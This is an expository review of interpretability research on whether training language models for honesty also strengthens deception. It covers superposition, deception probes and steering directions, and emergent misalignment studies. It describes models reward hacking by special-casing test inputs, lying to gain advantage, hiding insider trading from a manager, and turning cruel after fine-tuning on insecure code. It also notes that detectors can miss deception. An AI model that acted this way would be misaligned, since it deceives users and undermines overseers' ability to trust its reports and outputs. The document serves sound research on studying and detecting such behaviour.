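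The network relied on this overlap to recover some words. It recovered "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members fairly well in real text, but hardly at all when given one of these words alone. In 81% of the test samples that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words helped the network reconstruct that word. When similar words appeared without it, the ReLU and a negative bias usually kept the readout for "Beatles" at zero. A feature stored this way is recovered partly through the features it overlaps with, so training that changes those features is likely to change it too.

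In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons why features share dimensions. In incidental interference, a network packs unrelated features together because they seldom appear at the same time, as with marine biology and abstract algebra. In structural interference, features share dimensions because they are related. In their example, heads and tails lie at opposite ends of one line, and rock, paper and scissors lie at 120° to one another in a plane perpendicular to it. Strengthening rock by 0.5 would lower paper and scissors by 0.25 each and leave heads and tails unchanged. Honesty and deception could be opposed because of what they mean, as heads and tails are, since they may be two answers to the same question.

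### Overlaps that recur across models

If crowding alone decided which features overlap in language models, the overlapping pairs should differ between models, because each model starts from different random weights. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) compared two small open models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They used SAEs with 32,768 dictionary features each and measured the cosine between pairs of dictionary directions. To measure how similar two features were in meaning, they had a language model describe each feature in words and compared the descriptions numerically.

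Many pairs of features with unrelated descriptions overlapped strongly in both models. The researchers selected pairs with a cosine above 0.4, descriptions that were far apart, and a close match between the pair in one model and the pair in the other. They then had two language models check the resulting 459,229 pairs for less obvious connections. At least one found a plausible connection in 27.7% of them. Both rejected a pair linking Beethoven with frustration, though the researchers later suggested that accounts of his deafness might explain it.

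In a second test, one of the language models had to choose which of two feature pairs was more related. One pair overlapped strongly and the other weakly, but the descriptions within each pair differed equally. The model chose the strongly overlapping pair 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of these overlaps therefore probably reflect associations in the training text that the descriptions missed, but most remain unexplained.

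Features in a single model also overlap more than they would if placed at random. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 14.5% of the overlaps were 0.1 or higher, compared with the 1–2% expected for random pairs in that model's 512 dimensions. Part of the excess may come from the SAE splitting single features into several nearby directions.

Gong and colleagues (ICLR 2026) concluded that superposition in large language models "is NOT random". The evidence supports this well for the two small models but is mixed for larger ones. Patterns from the small models predicted effects in models with 8 to 70 billion parameters for some kinds of feature, such as locations in most of these models, but the advantage over random text was often only a few percentage points. For numbers in Gemma 2 9B, weakly overlapping features did slightly better than strongly overlapping ones.

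The recurrence test covered only strong positive overlaps, so it doesn't show whether opposite pairs also recur. But it gives another reason to treat 1/√n only as a baseline for honesty and deception, whose actual overlap could be much larger.

### Honest statements and texts about lying

The toy results' prediction for honesty and deception seems to depend on whether we look at single statements or whole texts. One statement is rarely both honest and deceptive, which favours opposing directions. But texts about lying, such as court reports, detective stories and advice about cheating partners, contain honest statements, deceptive ones and discussion of the difference. Honesty and deception appear together in these texts, which favours perpendicular or positively overlapping directions.

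The correlation between two features can differ greatly depending on whether each example is a sentence or a whole text. Suppose a collection has ten texts of ten sentences each. One text, about a fraud, has five plainly honest sentences and five plainly deceptive ones. Honesty is not at issue in the other nine, and neither the honesty feature nor the deception feature is active in them. If each sentence is an example, the two features never appear together, and their correlation is about −0.05. If each text is an example, both features are present in the fraud text and absent from the rest, so their correlation is 1.

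Toy experiments avoid this ambiguity by fixing the unit of text in advance. In the Wikipedia experiment, two words counted as appearing together if they were in the same block of 20 lines or paragraphs. A language model has no such fixed unit. Its activations at one token can represent both the current sentence and earlier text, so partway through the fraud text they could represent both that the subject is deceit and that the current sentence is true.

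The prediction therefore depends on which features are involved. Features for the topics of lying and truth probably appear together often. Features for "this statement is honest" and "this statement is deceptive" exclude each other and could point in opposite directions. A model may also have features for its own intention to inform or mislead, and those need not share directions with either pair. Researchers looking for an honesty direction could find any of these, depending on the text they use, so the sign of the overlap they measure may differ.

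### The argument that the two must rise together

The claim that training for honesty must also strengthen deception can be set out as six premises:

1. The model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions.
2. The features behind honesty and deception overlap.
3. Their overlap is positive.
4. The model's nonlinear layers do not filter out the spillover.
5. The rest of the training data does not correct it.
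6. Dispositions strengthen in proportion to the features behind them.

The first premise is very plausible for language models, but a large SAE dictionary doesn't prove it, because whoever trains the SAE chooses how many directions the dictionary has.

Shi and colleagues point out that having more feature directions than dimensions guarantees only that at least one pair is not perpendicular, so it doesn't show that these two features overlap. For example, four features fit in three dimensions with just one overlapping pair if the first two each get their own dimension and the other two point in opposite directions along the third.

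Mathematics does set a minimum for the overlaps as a whole, known as the Welch bound. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap, ignoring its sign, of

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. If it represented ten times as many features, at least one pair would have to overlap by 0.0198 or more. With a million features, that minimum would rise only to 0.0208, about the typical overlap of two random directions. Superposition therefore doesn't require overlaps larger than chance would produce, so a strong overlap between honesty and deception would need another cause, such as correlations in the training data.

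Superposition doesn't determine whether two directions overlap positively or negatively, and neither does the Welch bound, which constrains only squared overlaps. But the average overlap can't be too negative. If the d directions have unit length, the squared length of their sum is d plus twice the sum of the pairwise overlaps. This can't be negative, so the average overlap can't be lower than −1/(d − 1). For three directions the limit is −1/2, which is reached when they are 120° apart. With thousands of directions, the average can't be noticeably negative, though any particular pair can still be opposite.

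Minegishi and colleagues found some evidence that insecure code and toxicity overlap positively. In Gemma 2 2B, features of insecure code had an average similarity of 0.209 to toxic features, against 0.047 for features of secure code. The largest of 100 random cosines in this space would typically be about 0.05, which suggests that the secure-code figure is close to chance and the insecure-code figure is well above it. Their measure used only the largest cosines between two sets of 100 features, so it could not reveal negative overlaps. To find the sign of the overlap between honesty and deception, researchers have to extract a direction for each and compare the two directly.

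The premise that nonlinear layers let the spillover through is in some tension with the premise that features overlap, because filtering out spillover is what made superposition workable in the toy networks. It is unclear whether the filter still works after fine-tuning changes the feature strengths it was set for.

The pentagon network shows how the filter could fail. Its bias of −0.31 only just cancels the spillover onto neighbours from a feature of strength 1. If fine-tuning raised that strength to 1.5 and left the bias alone, a neighbour's raw readout would be about 0.46, and about 0.15 would pass the filter. The two more distant features would still read zero, because the spillover onto them is negative, and the filter removes negative spillover onto an inactive feature however large it becomes.

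If the training data includes both honest and deceptive situations and the loss penalises deception, a step that strengthened deception would raise the loss on some examples, and later steps would counteract it. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of honest answers might include no such examples, so the spillover could go uncorrected. The geometry of the shared directions doesn't determine whether this correction happens, and the evidence comes from whole training runs.

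The last premise, proportionality, treats dispositions as though they were readouts. But a model answering a question chooses among possible answers, so honest and deceptive answers compete. Suppose the model can answer honestly, deceive or refuse, and each option starts with a score of zero. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives each option 33.3%. Training raises the honesty score by 0.5 and, through an overlap of 0.6, the deception score by 0.3. The probability of an honest answer rises to 41.2%, that of a refusal falls to 25.0%, and that of a deceptive answer rises only to 33.8%. If the model could not refuse, the probability of deception would fall from 50% to 45%, even though its feature had grown stronger.

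A behaviour also rarely depends on one feature. Ivanov and colleagues cite an experiment on Gemma 2 2B in which changing the model's refusal behaviour required removing 2,538 dictionary features, and "backup" features became active when others were suppressed. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational. They did not test whether moving two features closer together or further apart changed misalignment.

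The word "must" is therefore too strong. Superposition implies only the first premise and the much weaker claim that some pair of features overlaps. A positive link is still possible, but each remaining step needs evidence about the particular features, data and behaviour.

### What honest and deceptive answers both need

Honesty and deception could also rise together without any overlap, because honest answers and deliberate lies both need a representation of the truth. They may also share a representation of what the listener believes, which makes a lie more convincing and helps an honest answer correct a misunderstanding. This argument is based on what the two tasks require and assumes that models perform them in roughly this way.

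Suppose a model answers questions that each have two possible answers. It intends to be honest 90% of the time and to lie 10% of the time, and its representation of the truth is right 70% of the time. It gives the answer it represents as true when it intends to be honest and the other answer when it intends to lie. Training on honest answers then makes the representation right 90% of the time without changing how often the model intends to lie.

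| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and true | 63% | 81% |
| Honest but mistaken | 27% | 9% |
| Lie that is false | 7% | 9% |
| Lie that is true by accident | 3% | 1% |

True honest answers and successful lies both become more common, and mistakes become less common. This would happen even if the features for truth, honest intention and deceptive intention were all perpendicular. The share of false answers falls from 34% to 18%, so a developer who counted false answers could easily conclude that the model had become much less deceptive, when it was lying just as often and more successfully.

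Whether this counts as a stronger disposition to deceive depends on whether "disposition" includes the model's ability to mislead or only its inclination to do so. The shared representation increases the ability. To change the inclination, training would have to alter something else, such as what the model does when lying would benefit it. A large enough drop in inclination could outweigh the gain in ability. For example, if the same training had also cut intended lies from 10% to 5%, successful lies would have fallen to 4.5%.

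The argument that honesty and deception share features is stronger for features that represent the truth than for features that represent the listener's beliefs. A model can answer many questions honestly without considering who is asking. Deception aims to create a false belief, so it depends more on knowing what the listener already believes. Training that sharpened the model's representation of the listener's beliefs, perhaps by rewarding answers tailored to the user, might therefore help deception more than honesty. But a model can tell some lies without using either kind of feature, for example by repeating a memorised false claim.

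Testing the model before and after honesty training could distinguish the two explanations, if the tests covered both instructions to lie and situations where lying would be advantageous but no one has asked for it. If training had only sharpened a shared representation of the truth, the model's instructed lies would more reliably be false, and it would lie without instruction about as often as before. If training had strengthened a deception feature through overlap, uninstructed lying would be more likely to increase, even on questions whose answers the model already represented correctly.

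## How language models represent honesty and deception

What happens to deception when training strengthens honesty also depends on how the model represents the two. Three pictures are plausible.

In the single-axis picture, one direction has honesty at one end and deception at the other, so a training step towards honesty is also a step away from deception. In the separate-features picture, honesty and deception have their own directions, which may be perpendicular. Training can then strengthen the honesty feature without changing the deception feature, although deceptive answers may still become rarer because honest ones compete with them. In the context-bound picture, "deception" is a human label for several behaviours, such as bluffing at cards, hiding a car's defects from a buyer, or lying because the prompt asks for it. Each behaviour has its own internal cause, so honesty training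 would change those that resemble the training examples and might not affect the others.

| Picture | When training strengthens honesty | Directions from two kinds of deception | Effect of adding a deception direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single axis | Deception weakens by the same amount | Almost identical | More deception and less honesty in every setting |
| Separate features | The deception feature stays the same | Almost identical | More deception, with the honesty feature unchanged |
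| Context-bound behaviours | Deception weakens only in similar settings | Different | More deception in some settings only |

Mixtures are also possible. For example, several context-bound behaviours could share one component.

### Finding a direction by subtraction

Most researchers find a deception direction by subtracting a model's average activations on honest text from its average activations on deceptive text. They call the opposite direction the honesty direction. Because this method defines the two directions as opposites, it can't show whether the model represents honesty and deception on a single axis or as separate features.

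Suppose that honest text activates a feature along (1, 0), deceptive text activates another along (0, 1), and neutral text activates neither. Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives (−1, 1), and the reverse subtraction gives (1, −1). The cosine between these two differences is −1, even though the features are perpendicular and their cosine is 0. To recover the two features, researchers have to subtract the neutral average from the honest and deceptive averages separately.

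Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, did this for a related pair of behaviours, reward hacking and declining to hack. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the developers did not intend, such as writing code that recognises a test's inputs and returns the expected answers. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, programming tasks with corrupted tests that an honest solution could not pass. They then compared sentences in which the model moved towards a hack with the rest of the same transcript, and did the same for sentences in which it declined to hack.

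The hacking and declining directions had a cosine of 0.35. If they were opposite ends of a single axis, the cosine would have been close to −1. It was probably positive because both kinds of sentence mark a decision, usually just before the model acts. To check this, Meek and colleagues built an "about to act" direction from turns that contained no hacking or declining. This direction had a cosine of 0.63 with the component that the hacking and declining directions share.

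The two directions have a cosine of 0.35, so that shared component accounts for about two-thirds of each direction's squared length ((1 + 0.35)/2 = 0.675). By the activation formula, moving the activation by 0.5 along the declining direction would raise the hacking readout by 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175. Much of that rise might only reflect that the model was readier to make a decision, which would not necessarily make it hack more.

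### Lies in short stories

For steering, Meek and colleagues subtracted the declining direction from the hacking direction to remove the component the two directions share. Without steering, the model hacked 27% of the corrupted coding tasks. When they used the new direction to push activations away from hacking at a strength of 6 or 8, the model hacked none in 60 runs.

They then used the same direction while the model wrote short stories in which someone asks the main character a question that is costly to answer honestly. A judge model labelled each answer. These are the percentages of stories in which the character lied, for four of the six plots:

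| Plot | Pushed away from hacking (−16) | No steering | Pushed towards hacking (+16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty claim for a broken stereo | 25% | 45% | 90% |
| Missing loaf of rye bread | 10% | 35% | 70% |
| Overstated résumé | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Stained sweater as a gift | 5% | 20% | 20% |

Across the six plots, the push towards hacking raised the rate of lying from 33% to 56%, and the push away lowered it only to 27%. In the stereo and bread plots, the rate changed as a single axis would predict. In the résumé plot, the character lied most often when the model was pushed away from hacking. Each percentage for a single plot comes from only 20 stories, so this increase could be chance, but a direction that controlled lying everywhere should have lowered the rate.

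A model that writes about a liar isn't deceiving its reader, so this result is weak evidence about the model's own honesty. It does show that a direction taken from one kind of misbehaviour can affect another kind to different degrees depending on details of the situation, even within one type of task.

### Lying on instruction and lying for advantage

Luikham (2026) makes a more direct comparison in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the largest model in this group of studies. Some prompts told the model to deceive. Others gave it a reason to deceive without asking it to, and Luikham calls the resulting deception spontaneous. The study also distinguished fabrication (making a false statement) from omission (leaving out something the user needs).

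Luikham took directions from the activations on the words of the model's answers. The instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, against about 0.011 for random directions. Squaring the cosines shows that the shared component accounts for only 27% and 19% of each direction's squared length, and the rest is specific to the setting. Neither the single-axis nor the separate-features picture predicts this partial overlap.

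Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, gave a similar result when trained to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. A probe trained on spontaneous deception classified 98% of instructed answers correctly, and the best probe trained on instructed deception classified 89% of spontaneous ones correctly. Both figures average the accuracy on honest and deceptive answers.

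Transfer was much worse when the probes also had to identify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed answers correctly classified 99.5% of honest answers, but 39% of spontaneous omissions and 16% of spontaneous fabrications. They had learned features of instructed fabrication that most spontaneous fabrications lacked.

### Reading a direction and writing along it

These measurements concern readable directions, which let an observer detect deception. A direction is writable if adding it to the activations makes the model deceive. Writability matters more for whether training can strengthen one disposition alone, because training has to change behaviour.

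*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested both properties on small open models. To test reading, Nyoma used probes on three models with between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. Because the models have different activation spaces, Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarities with the activations for 48 fixed prompts. Probes trained on one model and tested on another reached an average AUC of 0.933. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, and chance is 0.5.

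Prompt length may account for part of this score, since the prompts that asked for lies were longer. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between two of the models still scored 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Phi-3-mini fell from 0.96 to almost zero, meaning the probe ranked honest answers above lies. Nyoma could not tell whether length had produced the original score or the padding had disrupted Phi-3-mini.

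In the writing test, Nyoma took the average difference between lying and honest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B and added it to the model's activations while it answered eight factual questions. The correct word disappeared from all eight answers, but the new answers were incoherent, such as "Snowfall" for a question about Everest. No layer or strength produced a plausible false answer to any of the eight questions. Subtracting the difference while the model was lying did not restore the correct answer in any of eight cases.

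Nyoma concluded that deception in these models can be detected but not controlled. Eight questions are too few to establish this firmly, since a method that worked a quarter of the time would fail on all eight about one time in ten. The 0.933 figure is also for the probes, which differ from the vector Nyoma added, although the paper describes the two as one direction. The failure is still a good reason not to assume that something that detects deception can also be used to control it.

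Luikham found that at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, probes for spontaneous deception were close to chance, with 53% accuracy. Yet directions taken from that token steered the model better than directions taken from the answer.

A direction that a probe can use to detect lying may not change a model's behavior when added to its activations. One reason is that the direction may mark a consequence of lying. Once a model has written a false sentence, its activations may represent that the text is false, and a probe can detect this. Adding the same signal during an honest answer has no effect on the answer if the components that determine the next word don't use it.

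Luikham's probe at the last prompt token had an AUC of 0.604. If its scores are normally distributed, the averages for honest and deceptive cases differ by only about 0.37 standard deviations, too little to classify single cases reliably. But averaging over many cases can still locate the difference, and a push along it can be far larger than the natural variation. Large pushes can make answers incoherent, as they did in Nyoma's case.

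The best detector for a feature can point in a different direction from the feature itself. Suppose that deception is represented along (1, 0) and honesty along (0, 1), and that unrelated activity adds noise to the two coordinates with a correlation of 0.8. Subtracting part of the second coordinate from the first cancels much of this noise, so the best linear detector for deception is proportional to (1, −0.8). The best one for honesty is likewise proportional to (−0.8, 1). The cosine between the detectors is −1.6/1.64, or about −0.98, so comparing them would suggest that honesty and deception are almost exact opposites on a single axis, although the two features are perpendicular.

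A claim about two tendencies is poorly supported if it rests only on the angle between their directions. The angle between two detectors depends partly on the noise, and the angle between two directions found by subtracting averages depends on which averages researchers subtracted. Even the true writing directions would not be enough to support the claim, because a push along them also passes through the later layers.

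Luikham found that the directions for instructed and spontaneous omission were almost perpendicular at the last prompt token, with a cosine of 0.008, which is no more than chance. Yet steering with either one increased omission. Steering with the instructed direction on the spontaneous prompts raised a judge's omission score from 49.7 to 75.5 out of 100, and steering with the spontaneous direction on prompts that asked for honesty raised it from 1.1 to 80.9. A researcher who had only the cosine would have predicted almost no effect, although the two measurements are not exactly comparable because the cosine comes from layer 35 and the steering covered layers 19 to 32.

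For fabrication, the effect was also asymmetric, which cosine similarity can't capture. The instructed direction raised the score on spontaneous prompts from 6.2 to 84.8, but the spontaneous direction raised it only from 0 to 22.4 on prompts that asked for honesty.

### Machinery that several kinds of deception share

The strict context-bound picture also has difficulties, because some interventions developed in one setting work in others. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) built five settings, including a card game, a used-car sale and a job negotiation, in which a model could gain by misleading someone but was never told to. They cut off the models' written reasoning after different sentences, sampled 50 continuations from each point and looked for sentences after which deception became much more likely.

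They then searched for the attention heads involved. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a model has hundreds or thousands of them. For each head, they estimated how much the deceptive sentence's probability would fall if they replaced the head's output with its output on an honest continuation. Using only the card game, they selected 0.8% to 8.3% of the heads in four open reasoning models with about 7 to 20 billion parameters. Replacing these heads' outputs cut the probability of deceptive sentences in the other four settings by 31% to 77%. Replacing the outputs of random sets of heads usually cut it by less than 15%.

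Steering had a smaller effect on the models' later behavior. In a 7-billion-parameter model, Merrill and Srivastava added an honest-minus-deceptive direction at the selected heads for the first 50 tokens after the cut. The deception rate fell in every setting, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. They regard this drop as a lower bound on the effect of steering, because the model can return to deception once the steering stops.

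The labels are based on actions, which don't always show intent. In a maze game, for example, advice counted as deceptive whenever it was not on a shortest path, even if the model had only made a mistake. Some of the shared mechanisms could therefore be involved in poor or self-interested choices in general.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found a similarly small set of heads for instructed lying in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zeroing the output of 12 of its 1,024 heads reduced lying to about the rate at which the model gets such questions wrong anyway. Lying also depended on processing at the fixed tokens that the chat format places between the question and the answer, in a way that truth-telling did not.

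This suggests that instructed lying adds a step to truth-telling, which fits the view that honesty and deception are separate features better than the view that they are two ends of one axis. It may also explain why Luikham's steering directions worked best when taken from the last prompt token, if the larger Llama model prepares its answers in a similar place.

### Why deceptive answers are easier to overturn

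If lying requires something extra, it should be easier to disrupt than honesty. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave open models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as losing a raise by crediting a colleague. The models chose the honest option over a deceptive one about 80% of the time. Rewording the dilemma, sampling the model's reasoning again or adding random noise to its activations switched deceptive choices to honest ones more often than the reverse.

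The researchers conclude that deception occupies smaller and less stable regions of activation space than honesty does. However, a single axis could produce the same asymmetry. Suppose the model's position on the axis is normally distributed across dilemmas with a standard deviation of 1, and the model answers honestly whenever its position is above zero. If it is honest 80% of the time, its average position is 0.84. The honest cases then lie 1.19 above the threshold on average, and the deceptive ones only 0.56 below it. A random push is therefore more likely to overturn a deceptive answer, simply because honest answers are more common.

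A second experiment is harder to explain this way. Yuan and colleagues took pairs of runs that had ended in the same choice and gradually moved the activations from one run to the other. In Gemma-3-12B, the probability of that choice stayed above one half on all 192 paths between honest runs, but on only 161 of 192 paths between deceptive ones. This suggests that the deceptive states form several separate regions, as the context-bound picture predicts. In Qwen-3-4B, the probability stayed above one half on every path until the researchers added noise, so the separation may occur only in some models.

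Fragility also makes steering results harder to interpret. When Luikham steered fabricated answers in random directions, 35% became honest. Steering with the spontaneous deception direction made 86% honest, and the instructed deception direction made 97% honest. Much of the improvement was therefore specific to those directions, but a study without the random control would have overstated their effect. Honesty training that merely disturbs the model might likewise reduce deception for a while without strengthening honesty.

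### Deceptive outputs and deceptive mechanisms

A direction taken from deceptive outputs reflects whatever caused those outputs, which may not be a tendency to deceive. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, separates four inferences that researchers can get wrong:

- Deferred commitment: treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made it.
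- Selection: treating a false answer as the model's preference when random sampling picked it.
- Utility: treating a preference for a false answer as deceit without showing that the benefit of misleading someone contributed to it.
- Emergence: treating a deceptive strategy as the model's own when the prompt or the training data supplied it.

Shkolnikov ran tests on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one control, a selector picked at random between the true and false answers. It returned the false one about 53% of the time, although the models preferred the true answer in most cases. The transcripts therefore contained false reports that no deceptive mechanism had produced.

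Another experiment found better evidence for such a mechanism. The models played a trading agent that had used inside information and then had to report to a manager. Their preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma, and 13 points higher in Qwen, when the manager did not already know about it. The models were therefore responding to whether the report could mislead anyone. The effect depended heavily on the wording of the questions. In Gemma, it was 59 points with positively framed questions and 8 with negatively framed ones.

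Much of the deception came from the prompt. Telling the models exactly how to hide the tip raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 48 points and Qwen's by 24, compared with giving them only a goal and a reason to hide it. Honesty training on prompts that supply the tactic might mostly teach a model to ignore such tactics, and do little to reduce deception that the model works out for itself from a goal.

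A direction derived from instructed deception may partly represent obedience to an unusual request. Directions derived from spontaneous deception avoid that problem, but if the labels come from sampled answers, some of the "deceptive" examples may be answers the model did not prefer. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by reading the probabilities of the two options, though they did not test whether the model chose the deceptive option because it would mislead someone.

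Deferred commitment may also help explain why spontaneous deception was so hard to read at the end of the prompt, since the model may not yet have decided to deceive. In the reasoning models Merrill and Srivastava studied, the first sharp turn towards deception came on average between 57% and 67% of the way through the reasoning.

### Which picture fits best

The evidence fits the idea that deception is several behaviours that depend on context and share some mechanisms better than it fits any of the three pictures in its strict form. Two kinds of deception in the same model shared only about a fifth to a quarter of their directions, and one steering direction had a strong effect on lying in some stories and almost none in others. But probes and sets of attention heads transferred between settings far better than they would if each kind of deception had a separate cause.

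The strict single-axis picture fits worst. If it were right, hacking and declining to hack would point in opposite directions, and lying would use the same mechanisms as telling the truth, but the measurements are inconsistent with both. The idea that honesty and deception are separate features remains largely untested, because almost every study here defines honesty as the reverse of deception and so cannot detect a separate honesty feature. Testing for one would require comparing honest and deceptive answers with a neutral baseline, like the one Meek and colleagues used for hacking.

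Reversing "the honesty direction" has also had different effects in studies that constructed it differently. Reversing Nyoma's lie-minus-honest vector restored no true answers in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Reversing Luikham's vector in a 70-billion-parameter model turned most fabrications into honest answers, and worked better when the vector came from the prompt than from the answer. The studies used different models, prompts and positions, so nobody can yet attribute the difference in results to any one of these. It is also unclear whether these results hold for frontier models, which are much more capable.

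These mixed results suggest that honesty training would have partial and uneven spillover. If training pushed the activations 0.5 away from instructed fabrication, the cosine of 0.519 implies that the readout for spontaneous fabrication would fall by about 0.26 on the words of the answer. At the end of the prompt, where the cosine was 0.052, it would fall by only about 0.03. But steering one kind of deception had its largest effects on the other at the end of the prompt, so the cosines aren't enough to determine how large the spillover would be.

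## Testing whether feature overlap explains fine-tuning that spreads

A model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, may start giving cruel or dangerous answers to ordinary questions. Spillover would explain this if the features for insecure code lie close to features for harmful behaviour. Minegishi and colleagues checked whether they do in real models, and published enough figures to test the explanation against their results.

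### How the study measured overlap

Minegishi and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each of five open models, one on insecure code and the other on secure code. The models were Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, and gpt-oss 20B. A typical insecure script gave every user full access to a file, while the secure version let only the owner read it.

They then asked each model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. They left out answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the remaining answers as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. None of the five models gave a misaligned answer before fine-tuning.

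To find the features involved, the researchers added a request to classify each code sample as insecure or secure, and read the SAE's dictionary features at the last token. They kept the 100 features that correlated most strongly with each label. They found 100 toxic features similarly, by comparing very toxic text with barely toxic text. They measured the overlap between two groups by averaging the largest cosines between their features.

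The table shows their results beside the level expected by chance, which is the typical size of the largest of 100 cosines between random vectors in a space of each model's width n (about 2.5/√n).

| Model | Dimensions | Chance | Secure–toxic overlap | Insecure–toxic overlap | Misaligned after secure code | Misaligned after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
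| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,608 | 0.037 | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 2,880 | 0.047 | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

Insecure-code features overlap with toxic features about four times as much as chance in four of the models, and nearly eight times as much in Llama. Secure-code features overlap with them at close to the chance level in most of the models. But chance here means the overlap expected from random directions, which is a weak control because real features overlap more than random directions do. A stricter control would compare the toxic features with 100 features picked at random from the same dictionary.

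The measure may also be flawed because both groups come from one dictionary, so the same feature could appear in both and have a cosine of 1 with itself. Minegishi and colleagues do not mention removing such features. If 17 of the 100 insecure-code features in Gemma 2 2B were also on the toxic list, and the other 83 were no closer to the toxic features than the secure-code features are, the average would be 0.17 × 1 + 0.83 × 0.047 = 0.209, which is the published figure. A feature that responds to both insecure code and toxic text would be a shared mechanism.

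### Whether overlap predicts how much misbehaviour spreads

If overlap causes the spread, models with more overlap should give more misaligned answers. The three Gemma models fit this prediction. The 2B model has the highest insecure–toxic overlap and the most misaligned answers, and the 27B model has the lowest of both. But the two rankings would match by chance one time in six, and the larger models could be more robust for other reasons.

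The pattern does not hold across model families. Llama has by far the highest overlap but gave only 35 misaligned answers, while gpt-oss has less overlap than the two smaller Gemma models and gave 81. The rank correlation over all five models is 0.3, which means very little with so few models. The comparison across families is unreliable evidence for or against the overlap explanation, because the dictionaries have different sizes and come from different developers.

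The fall in overlap across the Gemma models is more informative than the order. Chance overlap shrinks as 1/√n in n dimensions, so if the 2B model's overlap of 0.209 shrank at that rate, the 9B model would have 0.168 and the 27B model 0.148. The measured values are 0.173 and 0.139. Crowding, where features overlap because the network is short of room, would produce a similar fall, although overlap between related features can also shrink when a network has more space. This is the study's best evidence for crowding, but it rests on three models.

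Minegishi and colleagues also fine-tuned the Gemma models on correct and incorrect advice about health, careers and the law. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Training data | Overlap with toxic features, correct version | Overlap with toxic features, faulty version | Misaligned after correct version | Misaligned after faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
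| Health advice | 0.049 | 0.254 | 30 | 297 |
| Career advice | 0.051 | 0.270 | 34 | 419 |
| Legal advice | 0.051 | 0.280 | 41 | 347 |

Here overlap puts the four subjects in nearly the right order, but it is much worse at predicting the size of the effect. The overlap for career advice is 29% higher than for code, while the number of misaligned answers is more than four times as high. A threshold in the later layers could turn a small difference in spillover into a large difference in behaviour. The form of the data could also explain the gap, because the advice data looks much more like the test questions than code does.

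Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested the effect of form by rewriting advice data as code and code data as advice while keeping the content the same. The code versions produced less misalignment in every model and dataset they tried, by 52.5% on average. Overlap between the features for the content cannot account for this difference.

The order by model size also doesn't hold for the advice data. For all three kinds of bad advice, the 9B model gave more misaligned answers than the 2B model (546 against 297 for health). For feature overlap to explain this, the 9B model's bad-advice features would have to lie closer to toxic features than the 2B model's do, even though its insecure-code features lie further away.

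### The effect of harmless data

The secure-code results are the hardest for the overlap explanation to account for. In Gemma 2 2B, secure-code features are no closer to toxic features than random directions are, yet fine-tuning on secure code produced 56 misaligned answers, 58% as many as insecure code. Fine-tuning on correct advice produced 30 to 41. Something other than closeness to toxic features must contribute to the misaligned answers in this model.

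Zhang and colleagues raise one possible explanation, catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites what earlier training taught. A chat model's good behaviour comes partly from safety training near the end of its development, and further fine-tuning on any subject could wear that away, even if the subject has no link to harm. In their experiments, the questions that fine-tuned models answered more harmfully tended to be the ones that the original pre-trained model, which had received no safety training, also answered more harmfully. The correlation was only about 0.3 on the two larger sets of questions, so forgetting explains at most part of the effect.

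*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on correct data rarely produced misaligned answers in the models it tested. In the Gemma family, the number of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on secure code fell from 56 to 16 to zero as model size increased, so the effect may occur mainly in small models.

A simple way to allow for the damage that any fine-tuning does is to subtract the secure-code count from the insecure-code count, assuming that this damage and the effect of the insecure code add up. That leaves 41 answers for the 2B model, 47 for the 9B, 6 for the 27B, 24 for Llama and 70 for gpt-oss. The 2B model no longer has the largest effect in the Gemma family, and gpt-oss, with the second-lowest overlap of the five, has the largest effect overall. So the match between overlap and misbehaviour within the Gemma family depends partly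 on how easily any fine-tuning damages the smallest model.

### Layers, training steps and filtered data

Minegishi and colleagues also found that, at virtually every layer, features from faulty data were closer to toxic features than features from correct data were. The overlap was highest in the early layers, which they take to mean that misalignment builds on low-level representations.

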